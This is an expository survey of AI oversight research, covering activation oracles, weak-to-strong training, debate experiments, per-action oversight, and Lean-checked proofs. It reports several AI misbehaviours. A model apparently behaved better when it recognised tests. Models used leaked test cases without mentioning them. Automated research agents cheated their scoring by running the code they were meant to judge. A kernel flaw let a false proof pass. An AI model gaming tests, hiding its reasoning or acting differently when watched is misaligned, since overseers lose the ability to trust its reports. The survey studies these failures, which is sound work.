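Researchers have to train a separate probe for each question they choose. An activation oracle is a language model that accepts activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by the question as text. At each placeholder, they add the activation under study to the oracle's own activation, after scaling the two to the same size.

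They trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a hidden instruction that another model was following, such as what tone it had to adopt
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations

The last kind needs no human labels, because any text already contains the answers. The oracles never trained on models with secrets, but when Karvonen and colleagues tested them on Cywiński's models, the oracles named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier internal technique. The figures for the coded instruction were 59 and 52 percent. This is an improvement, but an overseer who believed every answer about the secret word would be wrong nearly four times out of five.

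Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles invent details or give answers too vague to be false. Oracles may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, in which case an overseer learns nothing they couldn't learn by reading the text. Bauer and colleagues improved the training questions, but their oracles still frequently made things up.

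Asking the oracle the same question repeatedly helps separate right answers from wrong ones. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When the researchers drew ten answers per case and accepted only those that at least eight agreed on, 94.3 percent of the accepted answers were right, but 80.6 percent of cases got no answer. Checking for agreement filters out made-up answers that vary between attempts, but not a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

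*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which explains activations without being asked questions about them. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions grew more informative during training, although nothing rewarded them for being faithful or easy to understand. In principle, the two models could develop a private code. The Alignment Research Center found the same weakness in proposals to reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI.

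*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) made the output easier to check. Feng's reader takes a direction inside a model and writes example texts that should produce activations pointing the same way. Anyone can run the original model on those texts and measure whether they do. The examples activated 89 percent of the catalogued features that Feng had kept out of training. This check can confirm that the texts match the direction, but a person still has to work out what the texts have in common. That may be the hardest part when the concept has no human name, like some of those in AlphaZero.

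### Testing a reading by intervention

An overseer can also test a reading by changing the activation and observing what the model does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes such a test at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not behaved badly in any of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but researchers suspected that it had recognised them as tests. When they subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being evaluated, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 percent.

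Intervention was more useful than a comparison with labels because it didn't require anyone to know in advance how the model would behave outside a test. The result shows that the direction affects behaviour, but not that "being evaluated" fully describes it, since subtracting the direction may also have disturbed something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used their autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6 and again found cases in which the model represented a situation as a test without saying so, and they checked the findings with other methods.

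### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and an overseer can read it without special tools. Bauer and colleagues concede that reading this reasoning often gives the same insight as an activation oracle. The written reasoning is most useful when a task is too long for the model to complete without writing down intermediate steps.

A model's written reasoning may leave out what produced its answer. Cywiński and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, which found that models exploited information they had received by accident, such as leaked test cases for a programming problem, without mentioning it, so a reader would see only a plausible solution.

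Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A model's activations can still contain steps that its text omits. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. An improved version in *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) recovers intermediate steps more reliably. Both versions rely on the model being able to put a concept into words, so they are less likely to reveal concepts it can't express.

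### From full explanation to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team used to seek a complete account of how a network works, by dividing it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey announced a shift towards work that should help with safety within about 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, but translating activations into text had worked well enough for Anthropic to use it in monitors on deployed models. Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains.

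Some researchers still hope for fuller explanations. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units. Ordinary improvements to an image network's design raised the share of easily interpreted units in its last layer from almost none to at least 99 percent. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, researchers could know what each unit responds to without knowing what billions of them compute together.

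Overseers can usefully monitor a model without fully explaining how it works if they have examples of what they want to catch. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat to get a high score, and that probes can detect the cheating as it happens. Looking inside a model can also correct a false impression given by its behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the information rather than remove it, so a model that fails a test of this knowledge may still contain it.

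### When nobody knows the answer

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting a model's internal representations as beliefs. They should usually be accurate, fit together logically, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. Burns and colleagues tested accuracy and one aspect of logical consistency. Mallen and colleagues showed that a representation could still work when the context changed, though they trained a separate model for each subject. The intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested whether a representation affected what the model did. A representation that met all four conditions would be good evidence of what a model takes to be true, and would also count as knowledge in the thinner sense defined by use.

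Accuracy is the hardest condition to test in the cases where oversight most needs it. Researchers could grade the probes because they knew the sums, and the oracles because they had planted the secrets. Bauer and colleagues found that one oracle was right only half the time on a yes-or-no task because it nearly always answered "no", although its probabilities ranked the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83. Moving the threshold between "yes" and "no" could correct this bias, but people need some cases with known answers to choose the threshold.

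Astronomers faced a similar problem with telescopes. They tested them on things they could also see up close before trusting them on things they could not. The inference was sound because light from a distant ship and light from a planet obey the same laws. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a probe that works on easy questions should work on questions beyond human ability. The 75 percent that Mallen and colleagues recovered on harder questions is evidence that some probes carry over, but people knew the answers to those questions too.

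Mallen and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that a probe no more accurate than the model's own answers can still help if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions wrongly 10 percent of the time and a probe is wrong 20 percent of the time, independently. They agree on 74 percent of questions, and only 2.7 percent of those answers are wrong. If the probe's errors instead include every question the model gets wrong, they agree on 90 percent of questions, and 11 percent of those answers are wrong. An overseer who cannot check the answers sees only the rate of agreement, which is higher in the second case even though more of the shared answers are wrong.

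## Experiments in which weaker judges supervise stronger systems, 2022–2026

Methods for supervising superhuman systems are hard to test because, when nobody knows the right answers, researchers cannot tell whether the supervisors accepted them. Since 2022, researchers have worked around this by choosing supervisors who know less than the system and withholding the right answers from them until the experiment is over.

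### A model between novices and experts

Cotra proposed this approach in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the AI model sits between people who know less about a task than it does and experts who know more. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into an experimental design. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model trained on large amounts of both research and misinformation. They can question or retrain the model however they like, but they cannot consult doctors or medical texts. Once they are satisfied, doctors grade the result. If it is poor, the novices try another method.

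If the system knew more than every doctor, nobody could grade the novices' work, so the researchers hope to find a method that works on the first attempt.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version. Participants could only chat with the model, and published answer keys replaced experts. One group answered exam questions, some at professional level. The other had five minutes to answer each question on a story of about 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each question had four possible answers.

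| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or readers without a time limit (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants who used the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided, because they learned when to trust it. They found it good at recalling facts and bad at arithmetic. Some asked about each possible answer separately, clearing the conversation in between, to check whether its answers were consistent. For questions about the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

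The study reported results from only four people per task. The researchers left out a fifth person in each group who scored 84 or 89 percent without help and so was not a novice compared with the model. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, so participants could learn which tactics worked. Real overseers of a superhuman system would not get that feedback. Even so, when participants' combined vote on an exam question was as confident as the scale allowed, it was right only 81 percent of the time.

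The study is now interesting mainly for its design, because the model was far weaker than today's. The design can show that novices reach expert level with a model's help, but not that they could exceed it, because the experts' answers are the standard.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. Burns had earlier led the search for truth inside networks without human labels. The new method, developed at OpenAI, has three steps:

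1. Researchers train a small model on correct answers. Its accuracy on new questions is the weak score.
2. The small model labels another set of questions, making its usual mistakes, and the researchers train a large model on those labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best it can do.

They then calculate how far the large model got beyond its teacher:

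performance gap recovered = (result − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

If the small model scores 60 percent, the large model trained on its labels scores 75, and the ceiling (the large model's score when trained on correct answers) is 90, the performance gap recovered is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the large model copied the small one perfectly and 1 if it reached the ceiling. The measure does not reflect the size of the gap. With a weak score of 60 and a ceiling of 62, a large model that scored 61.8 would recover 0.9 of the gap and still be wrong on 38 percent of questions.

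A student can outdo its teacher because it has already learned a great deal from the text it was first trained on. A large model that can already tell a favourable film review from a hostile one needs the labels only to indicate that this is the difference that matters. The student may learn the task if the teacher's mistakes are harder to learn than the task itself, but if they are easy to learn, it may imitate the teacher, mistakes included, as the human simulator in the vault problem imitates a human.

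Burns and colleagues tested weaker models as supervisors of stronger ones on three kinds of task. The models were related to GPT-4, and the computing power used to train them differed by a factor of up to ten million.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20%, and often more than 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
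| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest teachers, but up to 40% or more when teacher and student were similar | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never more than 20% | Further training without labels, though most of the gap remained |

Rewarding the student for confidence lets it disagree with its teacher. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. It had little effect or did harm on some sets of questions and when teacher and student were close in ability, and none of the other remedies worked everywhere either.

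The poor result on chatbot replies is the most worrying, because developers train their chatbots using models that predict human preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training from human feedback will probably work badly for superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

Students also learned their teachers' mistakes. When a student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy on the chatbot task often rose and then fell before it had completed one pass through the training examples. Stopping at peak accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers, would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the performance gap on that task and about 15 points more on the language questions.

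More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why this may not hold for human supervisors. Future models will probably know a lot about how people think, which would make human mistakes easier to copy than a small model's. The training text also contains many examples of people doing the tested tasks well, so the students' ability to do them was probably easier to bring out than a superhuman ability would be.

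Later work has tried to separate a weak teacher's good labels from its bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a group of weak models to do this when the student's questions differ from those the teachers learned on. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the weak teacher's internal activations to estimate when its labels are reliable. According to the paper, confidently wrong labels can ruin the student's training when the questions change.

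### AI agents that did the research

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The copies had tools to run experiments and a forum for sharing results, and each started with a different vague suggestion. They had to get the best performance they could from a model with 4 billion parameters, using labels from one with half a billion. The larger model's task was again to predict which chatbot reply people prefer.

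Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 of it in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, combined weak labels with the consistency search that Burns published in 2022. That search finds a direction but does not determine which end of it means "true", so the agents' program chose the end that agreed with most of the weak labels. The program then gave more weight to examples on which the resulting probe and the weak teacher agreed.

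Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the agents' best method also worked on other tasks, recovering 0.94 of the gap in checking mathematics and 0.47 in checking computer code. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but worsened results on code.

A trial on a commercial model was less successful. Wen and colleagues adapted one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and gained half a percentage point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but its score in the full report is 0.78, well below the best, so the trial doesn't show whether a better method would have worked. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out enough of the model's existing knowledge. They also report that the agents tend to exploit features of the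 particular data and models they work with.

The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. The researchers caught both tricks and disqualified the entries. Limiting submissions stopped such behaviour only when the agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

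Those submissions are the main reason for caution about the 0.97 result. The agents never saw the correct answers, but a server scored their predictions against them, and the agents could submit as many sets as they liked and keep whatever raised the score. Supervisors of a superhuman system would have no such server. The result therefore shows only that AI agents can quickly find good training methods when somebody can measure success.

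*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) widened the range of problems by having agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce known faults such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods could beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers each submitted a single idea and could not improve it after seeing results. Anthropic cautions that the tests only approximate bad behaviour in the real world, and that nobody checked whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

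### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Weak-to-strong training relies on the student to avoid learning its teacher's mistakes. Debate is meant to prevent those mistakes by having two systems argue in front of the weaker judge. In two studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people did not significantly help judges answer hard questions about stories. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

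Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from language models. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw the question, both answers and three rounds of argument, but not the story. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program showed the judge which quotations matched the text.

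For comparison, the researchers tested what they call consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. They assigned the model the wrong answer half the time.

| Help the judge received | Human judges correct | Language-model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. A language model that could read the story scored 92.5 percent, and people who could read it had scored 89 percent on similar questions in earlier research. Debate therefore brought human judges close to the accuracy they would have had if they had read the story.

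The human results come from 47 questions and 21 judges, whom the researchers selected from 30 after a trial period. The judges were good at recognising when they might be wrong. In debates where judges could not ask questions, they gave 65 percent of their verdicts with at least 75 percent confidence, and 94 percent of those verdicts were correct. An overseer could use such a threshold to decide which cases need a closer look. Letting judges ask questions between rounds made no difference to their accuracy.

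Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, for example by having them write up to 16 versions of an argument and keep the most convincing one. This made judges less accurate in consultancies but more accurate in debates, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. The debate result supports the assumption behind debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for questions that a quotation can settle.

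The quotations were essential. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could have invented a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have had no way to detect it. They expect useful debates in other fields to need something similar, such as experimental data in physics. If a system's knowledge comes from its training and not from any document, it has nothing to quote. The models had also been trained to be honest, so the experiment shows little about a system skilled at deceiving.

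### When the judge lacks ability and not information

Khan's judges were at a disadvantage only because they had not read the story, just as the drone operator lacks the laser readings that the radio link leaves out. Supervisors of a superhuman system may have all the data and still be unable to follow its reasoning.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four language models of varying strength as judges, with no human participants. They used 128 questions from each of nine question sets. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, everyone had the same information and a weak judge differed from the debaters only in ability.

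Debate beat consultancy in every kind of task. The more demanding comparison is with a judge who gets no help at all:

- **When the judge lacked the article**, debate helped every judge except the weakest. Simply giving the judge the article helped more.
- **When a moderately weaker judge had the same information**, debate helped a little or not at all. GPT-3.5 improved by a statistically significant amount, but Gemini 1.0 Pro did not.
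- **When the judge was much weaker**, it did better without the debate. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, apparently could not make use of the arguments.
- **When the judge was as able as the debaters**, debate made it less accurate on text questions.

Longer debates did not help, and stronger debaters improved the judges' accuracy only slightly. Asking judges to write out their own reasoning first tended to make them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges then paid more attention to their own weaker reasoning than to the debaters'.

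These results are much less favourable to debate than Khan's. Kenton and colleagues remain optimistic, partly because developers train language models to answer questions directly and hardly ever to judge debates. Training them to judge might help. The theoretical argument that debate leads to truthful answers also applies only to debaters trained with the judge's verdicts as the reward, and neither study trained its debaters this way.

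Consultancy is a weak baseline because it makes the system argue for the wrong answer half the time, and few developers would build a system to do that. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the system argued for the answer it would have chosen. That answer was right 88 percent of the time on questions that came with an article, 84 percent on other text questions and 71 percent on questions with images.

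Judges who heard from a single consultant tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. Judges who heard a debate agreed with the system somewhat less often when it was right, but noticed its mistakes far more often. These two effects can cancel out in overall accuracy. Suppose a system answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. A judge who always agrees with it is also right 84 times but catches none of its 16 mistakes. If a judge who hears a debate accepts 90 percent of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones, that judge is also right about 84 times but catches eight mistakes. This judge is much more useful for oversight, especially if the verdicts will be used to train the system.

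These experiments matter outside the laboratory because most people who use AI are in the position of the weaker judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in effect judging a consultancy. It adds that in the 2023 experiments by Michael and colleagues, many of the judges' errors with human consultants came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

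### Wider gaps and longer tasks

The debate experiments compare a few judges with a few debaters, but overseers would also like to know how quickly supervision fails as the system pulls ahead. In 2025, Engels and colleagues modelled oversight as a game between rated players and studied how the chance of success depends on the gap in ability. Khan and colleagues rated their debaters with the Elo system, which was developed for chess. It converts a difference in ratings into a probability of winning:

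chance that the weaker player wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player rated 200 points below an opponent should win about 24 percent of games, one rated 400 points below about 9 percent, and one rated 800 points below about 1 percent.

An overseer's chances could be better or worse than this, because the overseer and the system it supervises have different tasks. Checking a quotation is easier than inventing a convincing lie around it, while finding one deliberate flaw in a large program may be harder than planting it. A gap in general ability therefore does not determine how often oversight succeeds, and researchers have to measure the success rate separately for each kind of task.

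Agents that carry out long tasks add another difficulty, because a bad action can do damage before anyone reaches a verdict. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, proposed a method for supervising each action as it comes. The agent suggests several actions and scores how useful each would be. A safe default, such as doing nothing, is always on the list. Several weaker overseers then score every action, each looking at something different, such as security or whether the action goes beyond the task. The method picks the action with the highest value of:

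usefulness − λ × (total difference between the overseers' scores for the action and for the default)

A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. If an action has a usefulness of 10 and the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the default by a total of 4, the action is worth 6 when λ is 1 and −2 when λ is 3. If the default is worth 0, the agent takes the action in the first case and does nothing in the second. The overseers do not have to understand the agent's plan or agree on what it should do.

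After each action, the method checks whether harm occurred and adjusts λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Here harm is 1 if the action broke a rule and 0 if it did not, α is the violation rate people will tolerate, and η is the step size. If α is 0.05 and η is 1, a violation raises λ by 0.95 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.05. One violation and 19 harmless actions cancel out, so λ stays level when the violation rate is 5 percent and rises when it is higher.

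Adding up all the adjustments over T actions gives:

average harm = α + (final λ − starting λ) / (η × T)

Once λ is high enough, the agent always chooses the default, and if the default is safe, λ stops rising. The last term therefore shrinks as T grows. If λ can rise by at most 5 and η is 0.1, the violation rate after 1,000 actions is at most 10 percent, and after 10,000 actions it is at most 5.5 percent. These bounds hold even if an adversary chooses the situations.

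Overman and Bayati tested the method on software-repair tasks, where weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was trying to do harm. Each repair was a separate task, so the experiment did not test oversight of one long project. They also tested the method on text games in which each choice affects what comes later, and it substantially reduced ethical violations without lowering reward. In both tests, the violation rate came close to the chosen target.

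The guarantee depends on somebody recognising harm after it happens. If an agent plants a flaw that nobody notices, the method records the action as harmless and becomes slightly less cautious. The method also controls only average harm, which gives little protection when a single mistake is irreversible. It is most useful for systems that make many small decisions with visible results.

### Use by AI companies

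*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors test whether staff understand AI-written work. It reports no documented case of a leading AI company using oversight protocols such as debate in production. Researchers have so far shown these protocols to work only in limited settings.

Anthropic's accounts of its automated researchers fit that statement. They describe one trial on its production training system, which produced no clear gain, and plans for further work on production-grade models, but no routine use. Companies may use methods they have not published, so the lack of documented routine use is only weak evidence that it does not happen.

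Companies use AI to check AI in simpler ways than in these experiments. Anthropic automatically reviews AI-written code and runs monitors that translate a model's activations into text. These checks may catch many problems, but they lack the tests against known answers that make the experiments informative. Without such tests, a company that sees few alarms cannot tell whether its systems behave well or its monitors miss problems.

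Better oversight methods could also speed up the development of systems that need them. A method that recovers more of a strong model's ability from weak labels produces a more capable model, whatever its developers' motives. Burns and colleagues list this as one advantage of their approach because it would make today's models easier to train as intended. But a company that relied on such a method could build systems that its staff could not monitor without it, and would then have no independent way to notice if the method stopped working.

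## Proofs that computers can check and people cannot read, 1976–2026

The experiments with weak judges needed an answer key. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof without one, even when no person can follow the whole argument. Since the 1970s, mathematicians and philosophers have argued about what such a check is worth.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest of them. Working largely by hand, they showed that this map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then showed that any map containing one of these arrangements can be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps can. The smallest map supposed to need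 a fifth colour could therefore be coloured with four, so no map needs a fifth. The calculations took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat them by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a mathematician can normally survey a proof, going through it and seeing that the conclusion follows, but that nobody had surveyed the proof of the four-color theorem. Anyone who accepted it had to trust that the machine worked and the program was correct, much as a scientist trusts an instrument. He concluded that the theorem rested partly on experiment, and that calling it proved changed the meaning of "proof".

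Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying an argument is how people find out whether it is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On this view, Appel and Haken had changed only the method of checking. This is a good answer about the word "proof", but Tymoczko's practical point still holds, because computers and programs do fail. People also make mistakes, and in the early 1980s a student who examined part of the proof found a significant error in the work done by hand. Appel and Haken then corrected it.

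### How Lean checks a proof

Appel and Haken's program was written for a single problem, so trusting it meant examining that program. A proof assistant is a general program that can check proofs in any branch of mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The four-colour theorem has had one since 2005. The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. It works in three stages:

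1. Somebody writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language, usually with definitions from a shared library called Mathlib. The library holds over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof as code. Lean expands this code into a complete chain of elementary steps.
3. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks that every step obeys the rules and that the chain ends in the stated theorem.

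For example, Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 and an operation S that gives the next number. Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). To check that 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel can apply them one at a time:

2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

A proof about prime numbers may need millions of steps, but each is about this simple.

The kernel's check does not depend on who wrote the proof. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's designers treat even the part that expands the code as untrusted, so the kernel has to reject a bad step wherever it comes from. An overseer therefore needn't know how an AI system found a proof or whether it was trying to deceive anyone.

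Formal proofs were rare for decades because they took so much labour to write. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 years of human work and about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI agents had written in 11 days.

### The Riemann hypothesis

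Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It states that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set. The hypothesis implies the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. It came without a paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*), but Alpöge posted a four-page note and the Lean code. He had guided the approach but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

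The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. They checked a plain export of the steps, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

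The Mathlib statement was public, and experts had vetted it, before Alpöge released anything. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the answer.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled, that the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted.

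At one minute per line and 2,000 hours a year, a reader would need about 142 years to read the original 17 million lines and less than eight months to read the short version. The proof was unreadable partly because of how Claude had written it, and machines fixed much of that problem within five days.

Reading every line of the proof would still not be enough to understand it. Rubinstein used several AI systems to prepare a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. The draft of 22 November has 265 pages and derives the hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to 13 further assumptions, none of which it proves outright. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the theorem is true before anyone had written a complete explanation of why.

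### Errors in a proof by people

Proofs written by people can also be too long to survey. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups are built from simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers are built from primes. To prove that the list of finite simple groups is complete, about 100 mathematicians wrote more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages.

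In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a 43.1-million-line formal version. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published work were small, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy.

The most serious flaw was in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result on which the classification depends. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem was still true, and Axiom supplied a new proof. The flaw had remained for 40 years in a field with many expert readers. This weakens Tymoczko's contrast between surveyed and computer-checked proofs, because people had trusted the classification on the word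 of many specialists, each vouching for a part.

### Whether the statement means what people intended

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether that is the statement they wanted. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. A careless version in Lean might read:

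for all whole numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a whole number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false, though Lean still accepts it as well-formed. The version that Anthropic's agents proved, reproduced in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026), adds the conditions a > 0, b > 0 and c > 0.

Someone would have noticed this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. An overly weak statement is more dangerous, since it may be easy to prove. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, according to Xena. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so.

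Checking a statement can be a large job. The formal classification of simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of which are not in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no infinite family. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false. But the proof would not expose a definition that is too broad. An extreme example is an entry for "any other simple group", which would make the list complete but useless as a classification.

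People also have to judge whether the formal proof matches any explanation that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked a chatbot to translate a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. The chatbot corrected the factors to (x − 1)²(x + 1) without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof.

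Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down in finite time. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four additional derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five. The researchers accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But someone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem holds is studying a different argument from the one Lean's kernel checked.

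### Whether the checker is sound

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture states that anyone who starts with a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, will eventually reach 1. The disproof used a flaw in Lean's kernel that allowed a proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows.

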